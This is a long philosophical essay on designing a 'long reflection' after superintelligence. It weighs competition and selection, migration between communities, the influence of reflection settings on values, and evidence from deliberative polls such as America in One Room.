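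Dai asked why Christiano was so confident that people would eventually correct their mistakes. Christiano was more afraid that they wouldn't get the chance, because AI might let them commit themselves permanently to a poor view. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Such restrictions address lock-in without requiring anyone to fight or go hungry, but they don't help people who remain free to change their minds and never do.

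### Selection rewards winning

Even if selection corrected norms in the past, it did not correct them towards moral truth. According to *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014), most contemporary discussion of whether evolution undermines our moral beliefs assumes that evolution did not select for true ones. Selection between societies does not favour true moral beliefs either, since a society that invades its neighbours and enslaves the survivors can do very well for centuries.

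By Hanson's measures, cultural evolution was working well in 1700, when slavery and serfdom were common. The campaigns against slavery and for women's rights came mostly later, when, by his account, it was breaking down. Some of these changes may have helped the societies that made them. Still, the period of strongest selection does not seem to have been one of great moral insight, and anyone who wants to restore that selection has to explain why it would produce better moral results next time.

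*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, raises the related objection that if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear what the problem is. Hanson replied in the comments that we value things about our culture that its replacement would discard, just as admirers of Roman culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. That is a good reason to worry, but it depends on our values and not on what selection favours.

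Hanson concedes in the interview that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), who both have large families, do not share what he values most in modern culture, open intellectual inquiry. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use his thesis to improve a long reflection, because the main selection pressure he thinks is left is differences in fertility, which would tend to replace people who are reflecting with people who don't want to. His best answer is that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else, so people who value inquiry need to combine it with habits that keep their communities going. A reflection whose members had no children and attracted no recruits would certainly fail, but that shows only that a reflection must meet some minimum standard of viability, not that more pressure would produce better thinking.

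Some researchers on cultural evolution also distrust selection as a guide. *My Culture Posts*, Hanson's list of his writings on culture, includes a post titled "Hail Richerson & Boyd". Yet Richerson, Boyd and Efferson argue that human evolution has left us with a deep tendency to exploit resources for short-term gain. They think deliberate choices are quite important in cultural evolution, alongside random variation and blind selection, and that we need to use policy-making to escape the effects of blind selection.

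Selection can even damage norms of thinking directly. In *Survival of the sloppiest*, a conversation with the cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino, Cutts (2026) describes how researchers pass their methods to students, who then compete for jobs. If sloppy methods produce more of what employers reward, they spread even though nobody is trying to cheat. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues more generally that competitors come to pursue whatever measurable stand-in for their goal brings success, and so lose the variety that long-term adaptation needs. Something similar happens in Hanson's own history, where states competing for power merged thousands of peasant cultures into nations and so removed much of the variety on which selection had worked.

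### Practical work without the danger

The obvious objection to Larks is that hunting, war and commerce teach facts, and facts alone can't settle what is valuable. Larks's first answer was that some moral truths may be connected to facts. To understand the value of autonomy, for example, we may need to know what happens when people are free to choose. Larks put more weight on a second answer, that practical work trains people to follow a chain of logic and stay open to new arguments, and they can then apply these habits to ethics. Even if engineers never do any philosophy, a society that depends on engineering will respect clear thinking.

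This is plausible, but Larks offered no evidence that the habits carry over. Germany had some of the best engineers in the world in the 1930s, and it still turned to Nazism. Even if the habits do carry over, people could acquire them without competing for their survival. A bridge designer learns from a failed load test even if no rival firm wants the contract and nobody is under the bridge. Ord's version of the long reflection would leave plenty of such work. Larks's argument is therefore a good reason not to fill a long reflection entirely with seminars, but a much weaker reason to keep anyone in danger. Larks went further and concluded that moral reflection should take place alongside economic growth and the settlement of space rather than before them.

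Christiano suggested that careful people could catch some of their own mistakes without competitive pressure. They would look for any choice that would make them lose out in a more competitive world and ask whether they still endorsed it. A community that stopped teaching mathematics might decide that it had merely become lazy, while one that refused to torture prisoners would presumably stand by its decision. He feared, though, that most people are not yet good enough at keeping themselves honest for this to work. He considered temporary restrictions for such people, which others would relax once those restricted had shown some competence.

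Hanson has also been looking for substitutes. In *Our Big Oops*, he accepts that more poverty, war and disease would do severe harm and might not work, and that breaking the world into small, insular groups would slow innovation. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, he suggests that a large group could adopt a measurable goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as a million people living in space by some date. The group would then choose its policies by futarchy, his scheme in which betting markets predict which policies would best achieve a goal. More recently, Hanson (2026) has warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

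Christiano's preferred compromise was to allow competition only where it is fairly safe. He thought it much better for states to compete at being good places to live than to fight wars. People could then leave a society whose members had persuaded each other of something foolish, and its government would notice. Larks had doubts about relying on migration, partly because a society can be pleasant to live in while depending on others to pay its bills or raise its children.

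## The case for many communities and free movement between them

Christiano's suggestion that states compete at being good places to live belongs to an older line of thought. On this middle view, a long reflection should contain many communities with different ways of life, which compete for members who join willingly and can leave. No community may conquer another. If a community goes badly wrong, it loses its members, but they remain safe. Communities still compete for a resource, since members are one, and over generations this competition also becomes selection. The view's defenders hope that good communities will attract willing members more easily than bad ones.

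### Mill, Nozick and MacAskill

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Because people are fallible, they need different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions. Anyone who wants to try a way of life should be free to do so, as long as they don't injure others, and everyone can then see how it turns out. Mill's own childhood was such an experiment, though he hadn't chosen it. His father raised him on Bentham's principles, and at 20 he became depressed when he realised that achieving all the reforms he was working for would not make him happy. He came to think that people find happiness mainly by aiming at something else, and he probably could not have learned this from reading Bentham.

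The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory on a similar idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his thought experiment, you can create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it can do the same and leave for their own. If you imagined a world in which everybody served you, your servants would leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. No stable world gives a member more than that member's presence is worth to the others, because if it did, the others would do better in a world without that member.

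For the real world, Nozick proposed a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities but cannot impose their vision on others. A commune could ban private property among its members as long as they were free to leave. He thought people would find good societies by trying many and abandoning the failures, since nobody knows enough to design the best one in advance. He admitted that real communities interfere with one another, that moving and finding out about alternatives take resources, and that some parents would not want their children to learn how people live elsewhere.

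In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes a "morally exploratory world", arranged so that cultural evolution leads towards morally better societies. This would require a variety of cultures, free speech, fairly free migration, and limits on any one culture's power so that it could not conquer the rest. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. He recognises that keeping everything else open might require fixing a few rules permanently, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

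MacAskill credited Mill with the idea of a marketplace in which the best ideas win. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) wrote in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that this attribution is false. Mill did not expect truth to win unaided, since he called the belief that it always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood.

### What migration measures

MacAskill made a fairly modest claim about migration: when people move from one society to another, that is at least some evidence that the second is better for those who moved. Let a and b be how good a person expects life to be in societies A and B, and let c be the cost of moving. The person moves from A to B if

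b − a > c

We therefore learn one thing from each move about the person who moved, given what they knew, but nothing about people who were already in B. If c is very large, we also learn almost nothing when someone stays in A, so movement has to be fairly free.

MacAskill rejected fertility and economic growth as signs of moral superiority, and he wanted to keep military strength from deciding which cultures survive. All three can increase without anyone judging the society to be good. When Romania's government banned most abortions in 1966, births nearly doubled the next year. An economy can grow quickly through forced labour, and winning a war mainly shows that a country had the stronger army. People don't choose the society they are born into or the one that conquers them, but migrants choose where they move, often at considerable sacrifice.

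But people choose where to live for many reasons, few of them moral. According to *Who migrates from developing countries*, migrants often name a lack of economic opportunity at home as a central motive, and surveys of migrants exclude everyone too poor to leave. Others move to join a husband or a sister, so their choice mainly reflects where that relative had already gone.

One reply is that a country's wealth comes partly from honest courts and competent government, so people who move for money sometimes end up with good institutions too, though wealth can also come from oil. A better reply is that a long reflection is supposed to take place after scarcity has ended, when wages should matter less and other differences between societies should matter more. People would still have family ties and would still want to be richer than their neighbours.

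### A richer society and a fairer one

Suppose Northland and Southland each have 500 high earners and 500 low earners. In Northland, high earners get 100 a year and low earners get 20. In Southland, high earners produce 90 and low earners produce 10, but all residents pool their income and each gets 50. Northland is richer on average (60 against 50) and Southland is more equal. Moving costs the equivalent of 5 a year, incomes in Northland don't change when people arrive, and everyone cares only about their own income.

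| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 people on 100, 500 on 20 | 1,000 people on 50 |
| After the first year | 1,000 high earners on 100 | 1,000 low earners on 10 |
| After the second year | 1,000 people on 100, 1,000 on 20 | Nobody |

In the first year, Southland's high earners go north and Northland's low earners go south. Net migration is zero, although half of all the people have moved. Southland now has no high earners to share their income, so everyone there gets 10, and in the second year they all leave for Northland.

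Every low earner preferred Southland while its high earners were there, although the final count alone would suggest that people prefer the richer society. The low earners who started in Southland have gone from 50 to 20, while its high earners have gone from 50 to 100. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the gains of the better-off count against the losses of the worst-off, which is the kind of moral question that migration was supposed to help answer.

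The low earners who moved south made a reasonable choice based on Southland as it was, not as it would be after everyone had moved. People answering surveys about migration also judge countries as they are, without the newcomers. *The migrants dilemma* describes an index, based on where people told pollsters they would like to live, which implied that the adult populations of the United States and Britain would grow by 62% and 60% if everyone got their wish.

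The figures do show that Southland's equality depended on people who preferred not to pay for it. An admirer of Nozick would count this against Southland, while an egalitarian would count it against the high earners. Kibbutzim faced the same problem, since equal shares gave their more skilled members a reason to leave. Governments face it when they tax. Hot Air's *Competition is healthy for governments too* (2012) points out that redistribution is harder when people and capital can move, and that American state and local taxes are less progressive than federal ones.

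Suppose that 300 of Southland's high earners had stayed, each giving up at least 45 a year to live in a fairer place. Their choice would be far better evidence about the value of fairness than any number of people moving for higher pay, so the most useful people to study are those who move or stay at a financial loss.

### Outsiders, caps and people who cannot move

Larks worries about societies that depend on others. For example, one society might raise many children while another raises none and is very slightly happier. When the children grow up, they move to the happier society, so migration favours a place that could not exist without the other. Muldoon (2021) argues more generally that systems in which people sort themselves into the communities they like can do quite serious harm to third parties, though advocates often present these systems as harmless to anyone who doesn't join.

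The natural reply is to make communities pay for the costs they impose on others. If the childless society reimbursed the other for raising its immigrants and people still wanted to live there, Larks's objection would be much weaker. Depending on others isn't a fault in itself, since a town of surgeons depends on farmers and pays for its food. Pollution and the loss of Southland's high earners are harder to price. Cato Institute's *Competition among states* discusses the argument that states that care about their environment won't sacrifice it to attract industry, and that each can choose the balance its citizens prefer. This argument is much weaker when pollution crosses borders.

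MacAskill suggested that limiting any one country's power might require international rules to stop it from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Larks objected that such a cap would ruin the test, because the United States and its closest allies might already be powerful enough to exceed it and would then have to turn immigrants away, however many wanted to come. People might also rush into any country that was nearing its cap. Larks added that the analogy is wrong, because antitrust law doesn't forbid a company from being a monopoly, only from becoming one by unfair means. Under a similar rule, a country could grow as large as it liked through immigration but not through slavery.

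Larks is right about the analogy, but MacAskill's worry remains, because a country that grew by entirely fair means could still conquer its neighbours. Counting applications instead of arrivals might help, though applying takes little effort and so is weaker evidence than moving. A popular society that reached its cap could also help people found a new state with the same laws, spreading its way of life without giving any one government more power. But the two states might then form an alliance, and Larks was already counting allies together.

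Some of those affected cannot move. By 1860, slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people who could not leave, yet judged by arrivals the country was one of the best societies on Earth, with about five million immigrants since 1820. Most of these immigrants settled in states without slavery, but those states also had more work for them. Farm animals are in a similar position to people who cannot leave, and so are future people, who may inherit debts and ruined soil from a country that was pleasant for earlier generations. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that most philosophers deny that well-being matters less because it lies in the future.

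Free movement can help some of those who stay behind. According to an Econlib post, when people emigrate to a more successful place, those at home hear about it, learn that things could be different and press for change. This can help poor villagers somewhat, but farm animals and people not yet born can't press for change. Others would have to look after their interests directly, and migration figures would not show how well they did it.

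### Who would enforce the rules

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) complained that MacAskill is fond of cultural evolution but uninterested in institutions "as selection mechanisms". MacAskill compared the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of competing philosophies more than 2,000 years ago. Schliesser pointed out that this age is also called the Warring States period, and that the Italian Renaissance likewise combined new ideas with constant war. He didn't think diversity of values requires war. Max Weber, for example, attributed such diversity to the division of labour. But anyone who wants diversity without war needs to explain which institutions would sustain it.

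According to Schliesser, the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is a small, local one, Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. Schliesser also finds a tension in MacAskill's views on larger powers. MacAskill fears that a world government would suppress variety, and he praises military rivalry for the technology it produces, but elsewhere he fears that a war between great powers could end humanity.

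The complaint seems fair. Under MacAskill's rules, somebody has to keep Northland's army at home, stop a sect from preventing its members from leaving, and decide when a country is too big. A body strong enough to do all this would be the strongest power in the world, and nobody could emigrate from it. So migration might test the communities inside the framework, but not the framework itself. Several states could share the job by restraining each other, but then peace would depend on none of them becoming too powerful.

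Children make enforcement harder still. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objected that protecting a plurality of values is different from tolerating people with closed-minded views who want no part in moral exploration. He quoted the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who held that our basic interest is in not being forced into ends we find repugnant, rather than in choosing our own ends. A sect might let adults leave but teach its children nothing about life outside. If the authorities leave it alone, we can infer very little from the fact that its children stay. If they make it teach about other ways of life, they force its members to act against their consciences, and Schliesser expected such coercion to lead to political resistance.

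A more optimistic answer is that the necessary institutions already exist. Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, observes that MacAskill does not directly address which social and political changes produced modern progress. It credits that progress to free speech, free markets, property rights, toleration and the rule of law. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, add that isolation has a drawback. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid corrupting ideas may die there, while one who goes out to preach may be persuaded by the audience. They admit that open exchange favours moral progress only if it tends towards truth rather than towards whatever spreads best.

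### Viatopia and the market alternative

MacAskill now treats Nozick's framework, the blogger Scott Alexander's similar "Archipelago" and his own morally exploratory world, along with the long reflection, as possible forms of his wider idea of viatopia. He lists them in notes to the newsletter version of his essay on viatopia, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026). He writes there that the core idea of the morally exploratory world is that free individual choice would lead to the best societies "winning out over time".

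This claim is bolder than the one about evidence. People can discount migration as evidence if they notice that everyone in Northland and Southland was motivated by money, but if migration decides which societies survive, Southland disappears whatever they conclude.

MacAskill also defines viatopia formally, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He sets that outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Goldstein and Salib object to aiming at a threshold. Suppose a coup by a well-meaning group has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 0.2 × 50% = 10%, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching viatopia. MacAskill could answer that he was defining a target, not telling anyone to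 ignore probabilities.

MacAskill thinks the long reflection might no longer need much calendar time, because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests starting with something like a one-month pause in AI development, which people could extend whenever they found they needed more time. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing the reflecting themselves. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) argues that AI can greatly speed up learning facts but not changing one's values, which takes experience and practice on the scale of a human life.

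A short reflection would leave little room for experiments in living. It takes at least 20 years to see how the children of a new community turn out, and longer to see whether they stay. Separate panels could answer the same question in a few months, but nobody could found a society in that time and see whether people wanted to live in it.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggested that markets might be the best path to viatopia. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm third parties, and let the future emerge from trade. The commenter appealed to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which concern what competitive markets achieve when nothing interferes with them.

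Ord replied that the theorems don't show that markets maximise social welfare. The first theorem is that the market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A world with one ecstatic person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. Ord thought that this redistribution is often responsible for most of the result. The commenter agreed that redistribution mattered, but thought existing taxes and transfers might be enough and were at least a better starting point than new institutions.

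Goldstein and Salib argue at length for markets governed by democracies. They worry that a long reflection would be illiberal in practice. At 3% growth a year, an economy is about 370 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted two centuries to prepare for such a change would have to hold growth down in the meantime. They suspect that if a long reflection allows ordinary growth and debate, liberal societies have been holding one for centuries, and they ask what its advocates would add.

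Ord's version avoids part of this dilemma, though it would still restrict settling space and building superintelligence. Markets are also limited because prices reflect what people already want, whereas the purpose of a long reflection is to find out what is worth wanting. Goldstein and Salib hope that democratic debate will improve people's values, but they doubt that the case for liberalism depends much on moral progress, because markets can promote welfare even when participants are selfish.

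## The case that no setting is neutral

Ord, Larks and MacAskill disagree about how much rivalry people need, but they all treat social conditions as helping or hindering people's search for good values. The conditions may also partly create those values. If the same person would become a utilitarian in one fair setting and a libertarian in another, there may be no fact about which view reflects what that person really values.

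Lukas Gloor gives the most detailed version of this view in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of nine posts defending moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths hold independently of what people value. He starts from a person's idealised values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. To make sense of “perfectly wise and informed”, we have to imagine how the person would become so. The *reflection environment* is the setting, tools and company available to them, and the *reflection strategy* is how they use these. People with a conservative strategy guard convictions they already have, while people with an open-minded strategy learn as much as possible before forming any. Gloor thinks hardly anyone should go to either extreme. Even an open-minded person has to become more conservative towards the end, or they would never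 reach an answer.

In a long reflection, other people's strategies would be part of everyone's environment. An open-minded person whose neighbours all guard their convictions will mostly hear advocacy, and may end up with different values from someone who lives among doubters.

### One mansion, several changes

Gloor's favourite thinking environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion by a lake in a forest. A well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser answers questions as neutrally as it can. It can also simulate conversations with historical figures and run virtual-reality experiments on copies of the visitor's mind. The visitor decides what to investigate and when to stop, and finally gives the adviser a precise statement of their values.

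Suppose Nora, who cares about both liberty and equality but doesn't know how to weigh them, moves into the mansion. We can then change one feature of it at a time.

If Nora spends years alone, she may become lonely and bored, which could affect her conclusions. If other people join her, she will want them to think well of her, and she may grow sympathetic to the values of those she loves. A socialist sister and a libertarian best friend would probably influence her differently, even if neither argued unfairly.

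*Competition.* Nora has nobody to beat and nothing to earn, so she may think more carefully than she would at home. But Gloor suggests competition may also stop people from adopting values they could never motivate themselves to live by. In the mansion, Nora could decide that an insect's life matters as much as a person's without sacrificing anything. In ordinary life she would soon find out whether she was willing to sweep the path before every step, as some Jain monks do. If she then gave up the belief, she might have corrected a mistake, or she might just have been too lazy to do what was right.

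While Nora reflects, the outside world is paused, so she has no poor people to help and no factory farms to close. Gloor quotes the writer Nate Soares on the desperation of realising that the world has far more terrible problems than one person can work on. That desperation leads some people to build their lives around doing good, but Nora would have no reason to feel it. Reflection might feel less like a mission and more like writing a novel she had long planned. Gloor expects she would be more likely to see herself as someone who keeps plans for utopia from going wrong than as someone who fights present injustice.

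He leaves open whether this would be good or bad. If a real long reflection followed the end of scarcity, many of the same causes would be gone, even though the world would not be paused. People who had never met anyone hungry might care less about preventing suffering and more about creating new happy lives. They might be seeing the question clearly, without an emergency to distract them, or they might have forgotten how bad suffering is. It is hard to tell which without already having a view on how much suffering matters.

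When Nora asks about taxation, the adviser has to frame its answer in some way. It could say that taxes take what people have earned, or that they repay what society made it possible to earn. Even if it gives both descriptions, it has to put one first. Gloor doubts that complete neutrality is possible, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, and the adviser's method will favour some conclusions.

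Nora could read about liberty or equality first. Gloor cites a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they fit everything they know into a consistent view. If the model is right, what she reads early has an advantage over what she reads later.

Pólya's urn, a simple model from probability theory, illustrates how large this advantage could be. Nora has a bag containing one red marble for liberty and one blue marble for equality. Each day she draws a marble at random, which stands for the consideration that occurs to her that day. She puts it back along with another of the same colour, because she is now slightly more attached to that principle. After a few thousand days the proportion of red marbles hardly changes, so her values look settled. But if 1,000 Noras did this, their final proportions would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. About 100 would end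 up with more than 90% red marbles and about 100 with more than 90% blue, although they all began with the same two marbles and followed the same rule.

Early influences matter most. If a friend adds a red marble before the first draw, Nora's chance of ending up with mostly red marbles rises from 50% to 75%. If the friend waits until day 100, the extra marble changes her expected final proportion of red by less than one percentage point.

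The model assumes that Nora cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. If her draws depended only on the quality of the arguments and not on what was already in the bag, all 1,000 Noras would end up with about the same proportion.

She could not avoid the problem by taking more time and reading everything. Dai has pointed out that the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, the twentieth round of replies contains about 3.5 billion of them. People have to use judgement to decide which branches to follow, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions.

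Gloor gives reasons to expect these influences but doesn't measure them. Perhaps most versions of Nora would agree on most things wherever they lived. In the mansion she could check by running copies of herself with different housemates and reading lists, though the copies might not want to take part. If 600 copies chose liberty and 400 chose equality, she would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, compromise, or trust the copy whose life seemed best to her.

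### What would people reflect for?

Dai, whom Gloor quotes, believes much of our thinking and discussion is tied to competition, including the need to signal intelligence, loyalty or wealth. If a long reflection removed the reasons to signal, people would need another motive for thinking hard about values.

Some people would have a reason to reflect. They might be curious, care about other people, or want to be sure before humanity did anything irreversible. Others, like one version of Christiano's Alice, might never want to think about the question, and under decoupling they would lose nothing by ignoring it. If most people were like that, the few who enjoy moral philosophy or want to convert others would do most of the reflecting, and there is no reason to think their values are typical.

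People can also begin an inquiry for status and continue it for better reasons. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay contest on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account he began out of literary ambition, but what he read about the slave trade horrified him. He won the prize, decided on the road to London that somebody had to stop the trade, and spent much of his life on the campaign that ended it. In a sheltered reflection, Clarkson would have had no prize to make him read about slavery, and there would have been no enslaved people for him to help. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that people who start with a selfish motive can still reach a sound conclusion.

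### Morality as a status game

Dai goes further and describes morality as "in large part a status game", in which people express values partly to raise their status. He thinks people rarely discuss this because talking about status tends to lower one's status. Hardly anyone would admit, for example, that they became a vegetarian to impress colleagues. He fears that this silence may be impossible to fix, whatever progress people make in technology or philosophy.

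This is one reason why he prefers a long self-correction to a long reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that in most places the status game penalises careful philosophy and strategy. He also thinks that every major moral theory has serious problems, that people overrate their own philosophical competence, and that nobody understands philosophy well enough to know how to fix this. He chose flaws that he expects to be hard to correct even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. If he is right, giving people another thousand years might just give them another thousand years of the same game. (Ord sees self-correction as part of the long reflection, not an alternative to it.)

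The status game has different rules in different places. Dai has spent much of his adult life on LessWrong, an online forum where, he says, members gain status by showing that others have not been careful or sceptical enough, and gain the most by offering new ideas supported by careful arguments. He is grateful for this and half-jokingly calls it the one true form of moral progress, but he admits that to outsiders it must look as absurd as any other niche status game.

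His example suggests that a long reflection could keep status and award it for careful inquiry, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as careful. One community might admire people who follow an argument to a shocking conclusion, while another might admire people who treat the shock as a sign that the argument is flawed. Each would probably think it was rewarding good reasoning. When MacAskill proposed arranging deliberation so that better arguments win over time, Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

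A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* replied that the status game might be a Chesterton's fence, something nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. The commenter thought that a culture which gave its highest rank to reflection would get little done, and that status and power motivate most people to do anything at all, especially now that religion has lost much of its influence. The commenter also argued that institutions survive partly because people defer to them whatever the quality of their work. Without such deference, all institutions might fall apart, even if it may be annoying that a politician's mediocre report gets 200 likes while a better analysis gets 5.

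The worry about getting little done matters less in a long reflection, because reflection is the goal. The point about motivation matters more, because people would no longer need to work to survive. Deference can hold together bad institutions as well as good ones, and a society that reflects for centuries needs some way to stop trusting the bad ones.

Dai seems to accept part of this. In another discussion he doubted that people could, or should, become much less concerned with status, since that concern seems to support morality and social order. In a note to his post he asked why no branch of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) openly uses people's wish for status to help the world. He suspected that open discussion might strengthen status motives and make people less altruistic. A commenter mentioned Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition,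 which recruits students from elite universities for competitive fellowships and presents doing good as the prestigious choice. Dai replied that he mainly wanted people to analyse how status-seeking and altruism diverge, not just to use status-seeking to promote altruism.

### Which idealised self?

Even if status played no part, fair procedures might lead to different conclusions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after an ideal process of reflection. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, Alfred wants to make his puppy happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

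A harder case is a hypothetical novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. More facts about the novel don't seem to help us decide whether an ideal process of reflection includes reading it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process.

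1. We could require only that the person know all the facts. But the order in which they learn the facts may matter, and facts alone don't tell them how to weigh one desire against another. A mind that could hold all the facts would also be so alien that its advice might look insane.
2. We could use whatever process the person favours now. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and those views may be mistaken too.
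3. We could use the process that their idealised self would favour. But this is circular, and someone who has been through brainwashing may sincerely approve of it.

He also considers a test that counts persuasion as illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. A drug that made people believe anything they heard would fail this test. But so would love of one's home town, since most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

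Groups have another problem, because they need a rule for combining their members' views. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing a guiding value by majority vote, two options at a time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Liberty | Equality | Tradition |
| Ben | Equality | Tradition | Liberty |
| Cara | Tradition | Liberty | Equality |

If they vote first on liberty and equality, liberty wins by two votes to one and then loses to tradition. If they start with equality and tradition, equality wins and then loses to liberty. If they start with tradition and liberty, tradition wins and then loses to equality. Whichever value is left out of the first vote becomes the guiding value, although everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. They could vote on the order, but each would want their own favourite left out of the first vote.

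Carlsmith still expects his possible idealised selves to agree on a lot. He thinks none of the remotely plausible ones would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. He suggests treating them as advisers, whom he can trust to different degrees, rather than as judges. He thinks that at some point people have to "actively create" themselves instead of trying to find out what a better version of themselves would say.

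### One right answer or several

The implications for the design of a long reflection depend on whether there are objective moral truths, as moral realism holds. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone who spends a century using the best method they know may still miss a factor, and a hypnotist could convince them that the answer is 2 × 2. Another participant objected that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, whereas a process of reflection might create its own goal.

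If the comparison with factoring is right, designers should judge a social setting by its accuracy, as they would an instrument. They should include competition, status or deadlines only if these help people find the truth. When two settings give incompatible answers, at least one of the answers is wrong. If many different settings give the same answer, that is evidence for it, though they could all share a flaw. For example, Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that most people who taste it give up their other values to eat more. Every community that tried it might agree that eating it was the highest good.

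If anti-realism is right, people who reflect in different settings can reach different conclusions without anyone having made a mistake. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and neither has misunderstood what fitness is. But a young athlete who trains with a marathon coach will probably become a marathon runner. Whoever designs a long reflection likewise chooses part of its outcome, so they need the participants' consent as well as expertise. They also have a reason to preserve several outcomes and look for a compromise between them.

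Anti-realism also gives people more reason to protect some convictions from the process. Nora has to make judgement calls about housemates and reading lists before she begins, and Gloor asks why someone qualified to make them isn't also qualified to form some moral convictions. She may well understand kindness better than she understands experiments on copies of her mind. A commenter objected that we are still confused about questions such as what consciousness is, and that protecting a belief from future arguments would be dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction need not be unchangeable. He wouldn't mind much if friends pressured him into liking beetroot, but he would mind if they changed his moral convictions in the same way. This is reasonable for one person, but if everyone exempted their most important convictions, the reflection could change only the less important ones.

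Nobody knows which view is right, so it makes sense to try more than one setting. But realists and anti-realists should treat the results differently. If 600 of Nora's copies choose liberty and 400 choose equality, a realist can count the majority as some evidence for liberty, if the copies are better than chance at finding the truth and don't all share the same bias. For an anti-realist, the split may mainly reflect who lived in each mansion, and giving more copies a socialist sister might have reversed it.

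## Group discussion experiments: who dominates and how opinions move

Researchers can't run copies of Nora in different settings, but they can put similar groups of people in those settings and see how their opinions change. Some of these experiments come close to the sheltered discussion that Habermas and Cohen had in mind, since participants have roughly equal standing in the room and little to win or lose. If their views still harden, converge for no good reason, or move towards those of the richest participants, removing competition for resources is not enough to make a discussion fair.

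### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Organisers survey the opinions of a random sample of the public, then send the participants a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Over a weekend or so, participants talk in randomly assigned small groups and question panels of experts who disagree with one another. Moderators bring up the arguments on each side without revealing their own opinions. Nobody has to agree on anything, and there are no shows of hands. At the end, participants answer the original questions again in private. Where possible, a control group that stayed at home does the same.

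Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe America in One Room, a large American discussion experiment. In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas, in groups of about 13. They and a control group of 844 people rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of the proposals, the parties began with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

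Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of these 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. Some of the shifts were very large.

| Proposal | Party that moved more | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
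| Accept fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Participants also came to like their opponents better. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. On all 26 proposals, people who started at either extreme (0 or 10) became more moderate. Some of this would have happened anyway, because anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but they moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same positions.

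It is harder to say whether the new opinions were better. Both parties moved towards positions more favourable to immigrants on four of the five polarised immigration proposals. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose stories became part of the discussion. Other participants may have learned something important from these stories, or personal stories may simply persuade people more than wage statistics do. Participants moved to the right on economic questions, so the organisers or the mood of the weekend probably did not push all opinions in one political direction.

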